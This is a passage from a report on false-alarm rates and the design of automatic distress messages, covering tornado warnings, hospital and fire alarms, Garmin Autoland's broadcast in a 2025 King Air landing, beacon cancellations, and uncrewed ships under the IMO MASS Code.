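These controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could recognize false alerts and ignore them. The false-alert rates were also moderate, from 28% to 58%. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. A controller there might go months without a genuine alert, and the American results can't show how well anyone would respond when one came.

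Estimates of the American rate vary too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded. If that method counted an alert as a nuisance because nobody responded, it could have misclassified real alerts that weary controllers ignored.

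### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), a statistical study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, found more deaths where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, with other factors held constant. Longer warning times lowered expected deaths by a similar amount, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that the weather service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

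This study counted casualties but had no data on whether people had taken shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015) surveyed residents within a month of severe weather and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. If the researchers measured the false alarm ratio in percentage points, as the size of their result suggests, ten extra points were associated with about 18% lower odds of taking action. They urged caution about the finding, partly because the simple correlations were very weak.

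*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Random error alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the earlier survey. In one pair of the 2019 paper's surveys, the estimated odds of taking action were 1.76 times as high in a county where every alarm was false as in one with no false alarms, with a 95% range of roughly 0.75 to 4.1 implied by the reported significance level. The earlier survey's result, extended to the same change in the false alarm rate, would cut the odds to about a seventh, which is below that range.

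The surveys asked different questions in different regions, and a county's false alarm ratio is a crude measure. The average respondent to Lim's surveys lived in a county with about 13 warnings in five years, and for about 30% of respondents every local warning had been false. Lim and colleagues also found that residents underestimated the false alarm rate, putting it at 39% on average when the average in their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking shelter. A ratio that people don't know seems unlikely to affect them directly, although they might pick up scepticism from neighbours or local broadcasters.

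Failure to take shelter is also weak evidence of distrust. In *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes in Georgia. They found people who followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the 16 people killed were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews could not include anyone who had ignored the warning and died, but a storm shelter would probably have helped many of these residents more than a more accurate warning.

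### A siren that everyone knew was wrong

The weather service doesn't announce that a tornado warning was false, but false alarms were impossible to miss in Carnation, Washington, a town of just over 2,000 people below a 200-foot dam. In July 2020, workers on the warning system accidentally set off a siren and a recorded voice telling residents that the dam had failed and that they should evacuate. The alarm sounded for more than 40 minutes while traffic jammed the road out. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years.

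The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and that she leaves town every Wednesday to avoid hearing the siren test. But the director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left it better prepared.

A false alarm with no good basis may do more damage than one from an uncertain forecast. Many people in Trainor's survey distinguished between reasonable warnings that no tornado followed and warnings that had no good basis. A tornado warning usually follows a real storm that people can see, but the siren in Carnation went off on a dry July morning, and residents could learn from it only that the siren was unreliable.

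### Hospital alarms

Hospital nurses hear far more alarms than either group, and researchers call the resulting loss of responsiveness alarm fatigue. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms in about 550 hours, and about 0.5% of them required action. After statistical adjustment, nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond, but only 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm.

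Nurses took about 15% longer to respond with each hour of a shift, but the number of needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours made no clear difference. Some of what looks like alarm fatigue may therefore be ordinary tiredness. Nurses also responded about twice as fast to children who had already had an alarm that needed action. They evidently used what they knew about each patient to decide which alarms could wait, much as the controllers used their radar.

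This helps explain why the findings differ. Bliss's students had little reason to treat one alarm differently from another of the same urgency, so they answered only some of them. People with other evidence can use it to decide which alarms to ignore, although checking may take time that a casualty doesn't have. Students in Dixon's experiment also learned after every trial whether they had been right, while most people under a tornado warning never learn the outcome. A dispatcher handling automatic crash calls is somewhere in between. Calls from the same kind of device look much alike, the dispatcher often learns that they were false, and the only further evidence may be a silent line. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to that job than the study of controllers, at least where no rule obliges the dispatcher to send help.

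### Services that stopped responding

Some services have responded to high false-alarm rates by changing the rules instead of relying on the judgement of tired staff. Since 29 October 2024, London Fire Brigade has not attended automatic fire alarms in most non-residential buildings between 7:00 and 20:30 unless a person reports a fire. The brigade says in *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) that it will use the time saved for fire prevention and training. According to the BBC, almost every other UK fire service already had a similar policy.

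London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024) explains that 99% of the automatic alarms crews attended were false. At that rate, crews attended about 525 fires along with the 52,000 false alarms. Attending every alarm is worthwhile only if waiting for a person to report a real fire does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless trip. That is unlikely in an office full of people who can smell smoke and dial 999, but quite possible in a building where people are asleep. The brigade therefore still answers automatic alarms from homes, hotels, hospitals, care homes and prisons. If a caller can't say whether a building is residential, the control room assumes it is and sends a crew.

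The rules on evidence are also sensible. Two smoke detectors going off together don't automatically count as a confirmed fire, perhaps because the same steam or dust can set off both. Water flowing through a sprinkler system does count, since it usually takes heat to open a sprinkler. The weak point is that the rules use the time of day to judge whether people are likely to be in the building. An office is usually empty on a Sunday afternoon, when a crew won't respond to an alarm unless a passerby sees smoke. Schools, which are also often empty, became exempt after a public consultation.

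The policy shifts some of the work to businesses, which must arrange for staff to investigate alarms safely. The brigade says the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 does not require it to attend an alarm when nobody suspects or has confirmed a fire. The 99% figure justifies the change but doesn't show whether it has caused harm. Finding that out would require comparing how far fires in the affected buildings had spread when crews arrived, before and after October 2024.

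Several US cities have similar rules for burglar alarms, known as verified response. In December 2000, police in Salt Lake City stopped attending ordinary burglar alarms unless someone at the scene, usually a private guard, had found signs of a crime. The number of alarm calls they attended fell by about 90%. Seattle adopted a version in October 2024 that also accepts audio or video evidence. Its police had received about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report. Such a rule almost guarantees a fall in call-outs, so the fall is weak evidence about whether burglars have benefited. Burglary rates also change for many other reasons, which makes a modest effect in one city hard to detect.

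Under these rules, the receiver waits for confirmation before responding, instead of the device waiting for it before sending the alarm. The rules work tolerably well for a shop or an office because a guard, a staff member or a camera can confirm the alarm, but after a car crash there may be nobody to confirm it.

### Making someone pay

Device makers choose how sensitive an alarm is, but public services bear most of the burden of false alarms. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, 50 of them to the maker through lawsuits and lost sales. A false alarm does one unit of harm to the emergency services and only 0.01 to the maker, through annoyed customers. By the threshold formula, the device should call for help when the probability of an emergency exceeds about 1%. The maker does best with a threshold of 0.02%, which would produce far more false alarms. Skiers who never noticed that their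 phones had called 911 had no reason to complain to Apple, so in some of the worst cases the maker doesn't suffer even that small harm.

Customers are unlikely to correct this. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested in a laboratory how much people would pay for warnings of different quality. When the danger was unlikely, participants did not lower their offers enough as false positives became more costly. They bore those costs themselves, and customers will presumably care even less about a dispatcher's time.

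A regulator could reduce false alarms by charging the maker for each one, but charging the full cost could raise the maker's threshold too far. In the example, a charge of one unit would raise it to about 2%, twice the right level, because the maker would then bear the whole cost of false alarms but only half the cost of misses. A charge of half a unit would set it at about 1%. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, so the regulator would do better to start with a low charge and watch for missed emergencies while raising it.

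Charging manufacturers for false calls would at least put the most pressure on those whose cars make them most often. The four groups of Finnish cars with the worst records made at least 680 false automatic calls, or about 15 for every 100 cars. At a hypothetical €200 a call, their manufacturers would pay about €30 per car, enough to make them look for the fault, while makers of models with almost no false calls would pay almost nothing.

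Fines for owners suit burglar alarms better than crash alarms. Many US cities require owners to register a burglar alarm and fine them after a few false alarms, and an owner can respond by moving a motion sensor or teaching the cleaner the code. The owner of a phone can't adjust its crash detection, only switch it off. Someone who fears a fine may turn it off, or cancel the countdown to an emergency call even when badly hurt. A fine makes more sense for an owner who ignores repeated notices of a fault.

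Registration is cheaper and has fewer side effects. It makes false alarms easier to resolve, as it does with beacons, but doesn't prevent them. The main difficulty is keeping the details up to date when owners move or sell the device.

Any system of charges also needs an agreed way to score alarms. If a call counts as genuine whenever an operator passes it on, a maker's score could improve just because cautious operators forward silent calls. Counting a call as false whenever nobody is injured would mean charging the maker for alerting rescuers to a driver stranded on a forest road. A workable system would record separately what set off the alarm, whether anyone answered, whether a crew went out and what it found. Makers would also have to disclose how many countdowns their customers cancelled.

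## What should an automatic distress message say, and how is it withdrawn?

An operator could more easily record what set off an alarm if the message included the cause. Garmin Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot, sends one of the most detailed automatic distress messages now in use. In its first full emergency, the alarm was justified, but the message gave the wrong cause.

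### How Autoland calls for help

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways Autoland can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. Autoland can also start on its own after it detects erratic flying and steadies the aircraft, or after a separate autopilot function has made an emergency descent because the cabin lost pressure. In both automatic cases, it first checks whether the pilot responds, and takes over if not.

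Some aircraft also check for long inactivity. In the King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, a message appears if nobody has touched the Garmin controls for 20 minutes, according to King Air Magazine (2023). The message turns amber with a chime a minute later, and after another 30 seconds it turns red and Autoland begins. After an emergency descent, the crew has one minute to act. In both cases, the crew can veto Autoland before the countdown ends.

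Autoland then sets the transponder to 7700 and broadcasts a Mayday on the pilot's last frequency, giving the aircraft's call sign and asking listeners to stand by. For the next 25 seconds it normally flies straight and level so that controllers can move other traffic. That is a short warning, since an aircraft at 200 knots covers about 1.4 nautical miles in that time. A second message includes the words "pilot incapacitation" and gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes to landing.

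The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, says the system sends later messages every five minutes on 121.5 MHz, the aviation emergency frequency. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, it also broadcasts on the tower's frequency every 90 seconds. Franklin's *Emergency Autoland* (2021) adds that the system listens for other radio traffic before transmitting.

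### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when its cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent function and then Autoland engaged, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that neither pilot was incapacitated. They had left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

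The tower's controllers heard a synthetic voice report "pilot incapacitation". According to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, no other voice from the aircraft appears on recordings of the tower frequency. The correct explanation, a loss of cabin pressure, was broadcast on a different frequency. A pilot who had just left the airport told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report it on 121.5 MHz. The Air Current describes a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots explains that they could talk only on that frequency unless they cancelled Autoland.

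An unexplained loss of pressure at that height can disable a crew within minutes, so an alarm was reasonable even though both pilots had oxygen. Giving the wrong reason probably made little difference, because Autoland would have stopped the aircraft on the runway whatever the controllers believed about the crew. The controllers closed the airport and sent emergency vehicles. Nobody needed treatment, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* mentions a local report that the response puzzled the fire department.

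The landing time in the message may have been a more serious error. AOPA reports that at about 2:10 p.m. the voice announced a landing in 19 minutes, and that the aircraft landed at about 2:20. If those times are right, the estimate was about nine minutes too long, which matters to a controller deciding how many other aircraft can land first.

The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB began collecting information to decide whether to open one too. Neither appears to have published findings in the year since. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event. More than 2,500 aircraft now have the system, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

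### Measurements and inferences

Autoland had measured a high cabin altitude and a lack of pilot input, but not the pilots' condition. The inference that they were incapacitated was wrong because both pilots were healthy and had chosen not to touch anything.

The wording reflects how regulators approved the system. The Air Current reports that the safety case for certification assumed an incapacitated crew, and the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to such emergencies. "Pilot incapacitation" would be accurate if everyone used the system only as the manual allows. The FAA describes the system as a response to "suspected pilot incapacitation", but the broadcast leaves out "suspected".

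A message limited to measurements would have stayed true. If a controller had heard "no pilot input, cabin altitude high" and then learned that someone speaking through an oxygen mask had reported a pressure problem, the two reports would have agreed. The high cabin altitude would also have suggested that the problem could be temporary, since pilots short of oxygen may recover at a lower altitude.

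A controller handling a dozen aircraft has little time to work out what a high cabin altitude implies. The phrase "pilot incapacitation" makes it clear that nobody is likely to answer and that an ambulance may be needed. But the Civil Aviation Authority already tells controllers and airports to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland activates, so the ambulance would come even if the message contained only measurements.

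Autoland's most reliable information is about its own behavior. It can't follow a controller's instructions, and it won't abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway. Neither fact is in the broadcast, so controllers have to remember both from training. Broadcasting "unable to follow instructions" would probably help them more than a guess about the pilot's health.

The pilots could not correct the message without cancelling Autoland. When someone on board uses the radio, the system delays its own messages for at least 30 seconds after they release the button, then resumes its programmed text. Letting a pilot delete the word "incapacitation" would be risky, because people short of oxygen often feel fine. Adding "occupant has transmitted on 121.5" to the next message would be safer, and the tower would know where to listen.

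### Phrases that controllers already know

IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international controllers' federation, argues for standard wording. ICAO has no standard phrase to announce that an aircraft has taken over in an emergency, and manufacturers design these systems as they like. After a loss of pressure, if the crew does not react, an Airbus A350 following its flight plan moves about three nautical miles to the right of its route, while Garmin's system by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left. An aircraft with either system may show the same emergency code, 7700, on the radar screen.

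Controllers may also struggle to learn each system's behaviour in advance. According to IFATCA's paper, Autoland can follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system, but the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority say it does not respond to them. A controller can't be expected to resolve a disagreement among specialists during an emergency.

Short phrases also save airtime. With the full call sign, the message broadcast near Denver has 31 words and takes about 19 seconds at 100 words a minute, the recommended maximum for aviation radio. Repeated every 90 seconds, it would take up about a fifth of the airtime on the tower's frequency just when the controller needs to redirect other aircraft. But replacing the inference "pilot incapacitation" with "no pilot input, cabin altitude high" would add only four words, or less than three seconds, so brevity is a weak argument for keeping it.

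A controller who misses part of a human pilot's message can ask the pilot to repeat it. The managers of SOLO, a European research project on pilot incapacitation, told IFATCA that they had not considered a "say again" function because the automatic messages repeat anyway. Participants at a project meeting in December 2025 suggested a dedicated transponder code for incapacitated crews, with a highlight on the controller's screen. The code would use no airtime. However, a code for "incapacitated" would have been as wrong near Denver as the spoken message was, so a code for "under automatic control" would be better.

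US procedure guards against controllers taking a distress message less seriously because they know a machine sent it. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice amending the controllers' manual, lists "a system-generated transmission from an aircraft" as an emergency declaration, alongside a pilot's own. It also warns that calls to the aircraft may go unanswered, so it helps the controller to know that the sender is automatic.

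Admitting uncertainty is harder, since "possible emergency" might get a half-hearted response. But in the King Air's case, something had almost certainly gone wrong, and the uncertainty was about the cause. A message can keep the word Mayday, which determines its priority, and say only as much about the cause as the sensors can support.

### What cars and beacons report about themselves

eCall's data message, known as the minimum set of data, has a single flag that shows whether the car or a person started the call. The European standard for the message, EN 15722, also includes a flag for test calls and one for whether the position is trustworthy. It does not require the car to explain which sensor reading set off the alarm.

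The first flag lets a dispatcher make a much better guess about whether a call is real before anyone speaks. In Maas's Dutch figures, operators passed on most of the automatic calls but few of the manual ones, so a call was more credible if a machine had started it.

Beacons vary in whether their messages show what activated them. In an older format for 406 MHz messages, one bit shows whether the beacon is a type that can activate itself, but not whether it did. A rescuer could easily confuse the two. Messages from an ELT(DT) show whether the crew, the crash sensor or the aircraft's distress logic activated it.

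| Message | Shows how the alarm started? | Gives a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoland broadcast | Names Autoland, but not which of the three routes started it | Always "pilot incapacitation" |
| eCall data | Yes, automatic or manual | Not required |
| 406 MHz beacon, older format | Only whether the beacon can start itself | Sometimes, if a person has entered a code such as fire or sinking |
| ELT(DT) | Yes, crew, crash sensor or distress logic | Not which flight condition set off the logic |

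Autoland could easily add the missing detail, because its software must already detect whether somebody pressed the button. A passenger who presses it has probably seen that the pilot is ill, so "pilot incapacitation" is a reasonable inference. The inference is weaker when Autoland activates after a loss of pressure, and weaker still when it activates after 20 minutes of inactivity in cruise.

### Withdrawing an alarm

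An ELT(DT) can send a separate cancellation message when an alert ends. Switching off the beacon is not enough to withdraw the alert, because its silence could mean either that the crew has recovered or that the aircraft has just hit the sea. Cospas-Sarsat reports that the 2025 edition of the international search and rescue manual includes sample cancellation messages so that rescue centres can recognise them.

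A cancellation sent by the distress logic shows only that the flight readings have returned to normal. An aircraft that has recovered from a violent upset may still have a damaged wing or injured people on board, so the rescue centre should contact the airline or the controllers before it stands down.

At sea, a person has to withdraw the alert. CEPT's *Handling and Usage of Emergency Position Indicating Radio Beacon* (2001), the European committee's report on false alerts, reprints the procedures that governments agreed in 1997:

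| Equipment that sent the false alert | What the crew must do |
|---|---|
| VHF digital calling | Reset it at once, then cancel by voice to all stations on channel 16 |
| Medium-frequency digital calling | Reset it, then cancel by voice on 2182 kHz |
| High-frequency digital calling | Reset it, then cancel by voice in every band that carried the alert |
| Inmarsat satellite terminal | Send a distress-priority message to the rescue coordination centre through the same earth station |
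| EPIRB | Contact the rescue coordination centre through a coast or earth station |

A voice cancellation must include the ship's name, call sign and radio identity number. The crew sends it by the same route as the alert so that it reaches the people who heard the original. On high-frequency radio, this can mean broadcasting the cancellation on several bands, because a ship listening on one band may not hear another. Baltimore County's school alarm had no such rule, and the cancellation did not stop the principal from passing the alert on.

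None of the five programmed Autoland messages listed by the Civil Aviation Authority withdraws the Mayday, so a pilot who takes back control has to explain the situation to controllers. In September 2024 an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas, and preliminary data showed that Autoland had activated twice, for ten seconds each time. The pilot landed the aircraft. If either activation sent a Mayday, the system would not have sent a message withdrawing it. A sixth message, such as "Autoland off, pilot has control", would fix this as long as controllers still asked the pilot to confirm.

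### The danger of an easy cancel

A pilot can stop Autoland with one press of the autopilot button or the disconnect button on the controls. It has to be that easy because a healthy pilot may need to avoid another aircraft immediately. But a confused pilot or frightened passenger can press the same button. Garmin's executive vice president, Phil Straub, told The Air Current that the company had worried about frantic passengers and designed the touchscreen radio partly to keep their hands away from the controls. According to 50SkyShades' *FAA certification for Garmin Autoland on general aviation aircraft achieved*, the display shows passengers how to restart the system after an accidental cancellation.

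A designer could separate control of the aircraft from control of the alarm. The pilot would regain control of the aircraft with one press, but the emergency would stay open until a controller had spoken to the pilot and was satisfied with the answers. Each mistaken activation would require a short conversation, but this would protect a pilot whose judgement was still impaired by lack of oxygen, since slurred or muddled answers would alert the controller.

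The same idea could work for phones and watches. In the invented example of a wearable device, 805 people answered "I'm fine", and five of them needed help. Suppose the device reported every cancelled alarm to an operator, who then called the owner. If the calls found all five people, they would be worth making as long as missing a person who needed help was more than 161 times as bad as the trouble of one call. Some dazed people would presumably insist again that they were fine, so the real threshold would be higher. Many owners would also object to a device that reported an alarm they had just cancelled.

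Distress beacons on airliners avoid this danger because the crew cannot cancel an alert that the logic started. However, a false alert then continues until the logic corrects itself, so crews using such a system need a good way to tell controllers that they are safe.

### Asking questions after the alarm

For most of their history, satellite beacons could only transmit, so a person on a life raft could switch one on without ever learning whether anyone had received the signal. The Return Link Service, fully operational since March 2021, sends an acknowledgement to compatible beacons once the system has received and located the signal. This can help someone decide to stay put and save energy, and it may also alert someone who has switched on a beacon by mistake.

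The acknowledgement confirms that the satellite system has received the alert, not that a crew is on its way. The national contact point still has to act, and some contact points do not respond reliably. It would therefore be accurate to label the light "signal received", but not "help is coming".

Two-way beacons would let rescuers ask what has happened. In October 2025 the Cospas-Sarsat Council approved the operational concept and high-level requirements for them. A person in distress could report how many people need help, how serious the situation is and what is around them, and rescuers could send advice on staying safe. The service is for second-generation beacons, which transmit more information than older ones. Experts were still working out the details in 2026.

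How much two-way messages reduce false alarms will depend on who replies. If half the people behind false alerts replied that they had made a mistake, rescuers would have about 14 unexplained false alerts for each real one, instead of 28. Most of these replies would come from people holding a beacon they had switched on by accident. Nobody would be there to reply if the beacon was in a rubbish dump or an empty hangar.

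An unconscious sailor cannot answer a question about whether an alert is real. Two-way messaging handles this better than requiring confirmation before an alert is sent, because the question comes after the alert has reached rescuers. If nobody answers, they still have a position and a reason to search. That advantage would disappear if rescue centres treated an unanswered question as a sign that the alert was false. The rules for using these beacons should therefore state that only a reply can lower an alert's priority.

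## What should a ship, drone or car with no crew signal?

When a crewed ship doesn't answer rescuers, they have a reason to search. A ship with no crew has nobody aboard to answer even when nothing is wrong, and rescuers might risk their lives to reach an empty hull. Before choosing what should trigger a distress signal from an uncrewed vehicle, a designer therefore needs to know whether the vehicle can be in distress.

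### Can an empty vehicle be in distress?

The radio rules suggest that a distress alert can be for a vehicle with no one aboard. Under the 2007 wording of ITU's *Distress and safety communications*, a distress alert can be for a "mobile unit or person". A mobile unit is any ship, aircraft or other vehicle, with or without people in it.

The rescue conventions are less consistent. In the original 1979 text of the maritime search and rescue convention (reproduced by Indonesia's audit board, BPK, 2012), the two milder phases concern the safety of a vessel and the persons on board. The distress phase requires only that a vessel or a person be in danger, so an empty ship could qualify. In the amended text (published by the Red Cross federation, IFRC, 2020), the mildest phase covers "a person, a vessel or other craft", so an empty ship could now qualify for that phase too. The drafters probably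 weren't thinking of crewless ships. The aviation definition refers to "an aircraft and its occupants", which seems to leave out drones.

*SAR Matters*, a column from the International Maritime Rescue Federation, argues that the definition of distress should refer only to people, not craft. A drone crash puts nobody in distress unless the drone hits someone. National policymakers objected that a definition based only on people would also apply on land, where the conventions don't, and that some countries' emergency laws rely on the idea of a craft in difficulty. These objections concern budgets and jurisdiction, so they don't really answer the federation's point about empty craft.

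The duty to rescue already follows the federation's approach. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight*, a legal analysis from the German Aerospace Center, explains that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges ships to help persons in danger. A distress alert from a ship with no one aboard would give it priority on the radio, but nearby ships would have no duty to save its cargo. They would still have to set out if they didn't know that no one was aboard. The alert should therefore include the number of people aboard, and the ITU rules allow it to carry any information that might help rescuers.

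The legal definitions combine dangers that call for different signals. This table separates them.

| Case | Danger to the machine | Danger to people nearby | Danger to people inside | Most suitable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cargo ship on fire in open sea | Grave | Low, unless the cargo could explode or spread toxic smoke | None, if it really is empty | Urgency message |
| The same ship drifting towards a ferry | Grave | Depends on whether the ferry can move away | None | Warning to the ferry; distress if it can't get clear |
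| Drone without a radio link over a town | Uncertain | Low on its programmed route, high if it is falling | None | Lost-link code; emergency code if it can't fly safely |
| Driverless car with an unconscious passenger | None | Low if it has parked safely | Grave | Call to the emergency services |

A distress alert from the burning ship would be lawful under the ITU wording, but an urgency message would usually be better because it can still bring a firefighting tug without suggesting that people are about to die. If missing a fire on a crewed ship is 1,000 times as bad as sending a needless distress alert, an alert is justified once the probability of fire exceeds about 0.1%. If a miss is only ten times as bad when nobody is aboard, that threshold rises to about 9%. A stowaway or repair worker could still be on a ship that should be empty, so "no crew aboard" is a safer message than "nobody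 aboard".

If the ferry in the second case has working engines, its crew need a warning more than a rescue. The collision regulations already provide one: a ship that can't manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. Someone should also call the ferry and broadcast a safety message to other traffic. If the ferry is 5.5 nautical miles away and doing 20 knots towards a ship that is drifting towards it at 2 knots, they will meet in 15 minutes. A two-minute check by a remote operator would leave the ferry plenty of time to turn.

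If the ferry has broken down, its passengers may be in distress. Its crew would normally send the MAYDAY, but the cargo ship can relay one if the crew can't communicate. If the cargo ship had sent an urgency message asking others to act and then regained power, a US rule reproduced by Chan Robles would require it to cancel the message as soon as it was known that the action was no longer necessary.

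### What the MASS Code leaves open

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if they also have a crew. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the Code is for ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable.

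The Code has no rule on when an uncrewed ship should send a distress alert or whether software may decide to send one. It supplements SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, so the ordinary radio rules still apply. A remote control station should be able to monitor the ship's radio traffic and communicate through the ship, so someone ashore could call MAYDAY on the ship's own radio. The company's emergency plans should also include procedures for contacting help ashore.

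A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times under IMO's Code. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

The rule that a person must authorise a distress alert is easier to follow for a ship with no crew than on a sinking ship with one, because that person may be safe in an office. The main objection to asking for confirmation first, that an unconscious person can't give it, is therefore much weaker for an empty ship. But a fire on board could destroy the radio link, and the request would then not reach even an unharmed master.

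Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, criticises the draft Code for defining autonomous functions as working without human intervention while also requiring human oversight and control. The final Code keeps both provisions. This tension is manageable for distress signals because a master could authorise particular automatic messages before the voyage, much as a float-free beacon already has advance permission to transmit.

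### Alarms that stay inside the company

The Code's chapter on alert management mainly covers alerts to the people running the ship. A ship that can't stay within the conditions it was designed for should enter a "fallback state", a planned safe condition. It should alert its crew and remote operators when it enters that state, when it can't enter it, or when a serious equipment failure occurs. The master should receive alerts at all times. The chapter doesn't require the ship to tell a rescue coordination centre or nearby vessels when it enters a fallback state.

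That is mostly sensible, since many fallback states will be harmless. A ship might slow down because its satellite connection is unreliable, then speed up again a few minutes later. If it broadcast every such event, other crews would soon have little reason to take the alerts seriously.

Under the fire chapter, a ship should have separate means of detecting and confirming a fire, to protect against a fault in only one of them. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, a second one should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. If the ship is empty, nobody aboard hears the second alarm, and it may not sound at a control station ashore if the link is down.

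So the Code provides no outside signal when a fire is confirmed, the link is down and nobody has acknowledged the alarm, which is when one is most needed. A government applying the Code could require a countdown with veto, in which the ship sends an urgency message after two minutes unless the master, who is ashore, cancels it. Losing the link alone should not start the countdown, because connections fail far more often than ships catch fire.

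Under IMO's Code, remote operators or software should also be able to drop the ship's anchor in an emergency. In shallow water, anchoring could protect the ferry more reliably than any message.

If the ship sinks, it may send a distress signal anyway. Unless the flag state grants an exemption, SOLAS requires cargo ships of this size to carry a float-free beacon, which will send much the same alert whether or not the ship has a crew. Owners should therefore register the remote operations centre's telephone number with the beacon. The master could then tell rescuers that the ship had no crew and whether any visitors might have been aboard.

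Under ITU's rules, governments must report a false alert as an infringement if rescuers can't verify it because the ship didn't respond to their calls. This could happen to an uncrewed ship if a faulty sensor set off an alert and a broken link kept anyone from answering. However, the rules count an alert as false only if there was no "indication" of distress when it was sent, and an owner might argue that a sensor reading was an indication, even if it was wrong.

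IMO has time to settle these questions. It plans to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). DNV, a company that certifies ships, adds in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that the code will take effect in 2032 at the earliest and that governments may revisit the timetable. IMO will first collect experience from ships using the voluntary version. InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communication and Search and Rescue, 13th Session* (2026) reports that the body responsible for maritime radio and rescue will help revise the code, so it would be a natural place to propose a rule on automatic distress messages.

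### When someone else is in distress

An uncrewed ship must also respond to other people's signals. Its radio already monitors for digital distress alerts automatically, and the remote station can pass an alert to the master, who decides whether the ship should go to help.

If neither a coast station nor another vessel acknowledges the alert within five minutes, the ITU rules require the ship to relay it. Software could measure the five minutes and prepare the message. When the vessel in distress can't communicate, a relay also depends on whether the master or another responsible person on the assisting vessel thinks more help is needed, a judgement that is harder to automate. According to DNV, in May 2026 IMO approved a revised procedure for ships responding to digital distress alerts.

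A ship without a crew may have to do more than pass on a distress message. Some legal writers argue that nobody can reasonably expect such a ship to rescue people, because the law of the sea requires only action that is reasonable in the circumstances. Halog replies that owners can prepare for rescue when they design the ship, by including equipment for survivors to climb aboard and a space with food, water and medical supplies. On this view, owners can't use the ship's design as an excuse for failing to help.

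IMO largely agrees with Halog. Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports IMO's decision that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress. Under the final Code, the ship should have a rescue plan, and any rescue equipment provided should be usable by survivors without a crew's help. The ship should also accommodate survivors safely until they reach a place of safety and give them a way to talk to the remote operations centre.

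Two things weaken these provisions. The rule on equipment covers whatever is "provided on board" but doesn't list what an owner must provide. A government may also waive whole chapters of this part of the Code, depending on how the ship will operate, although the wider duty to rescue would still apply.

The master should be physically aboard whenever "crew or persons" are on the ship. This seems to conflict with rescuing survivors, because a master ashore can't join the ship the moment it picks them up. The drafters presumably didn't mean to forbid such rescues, and the mandatory version should include an exception. If the ship catches fire with survivors aboard, it should send a distress alert that includes their number, rather than an urgency message.

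### Drones that lose their radio link

A drone that loses contact with its pilot may still be flying normally. In the United States, a drone with a transponder may send code 7400 to show that it has lost its control link. It then follows a programmed procedure, which might take it to a holding point or back to base. The air traffic controller looks up that procedure and keeps other aircraft clear. If the drone deviates from the procedure, the controller treats this as a possible emergency.

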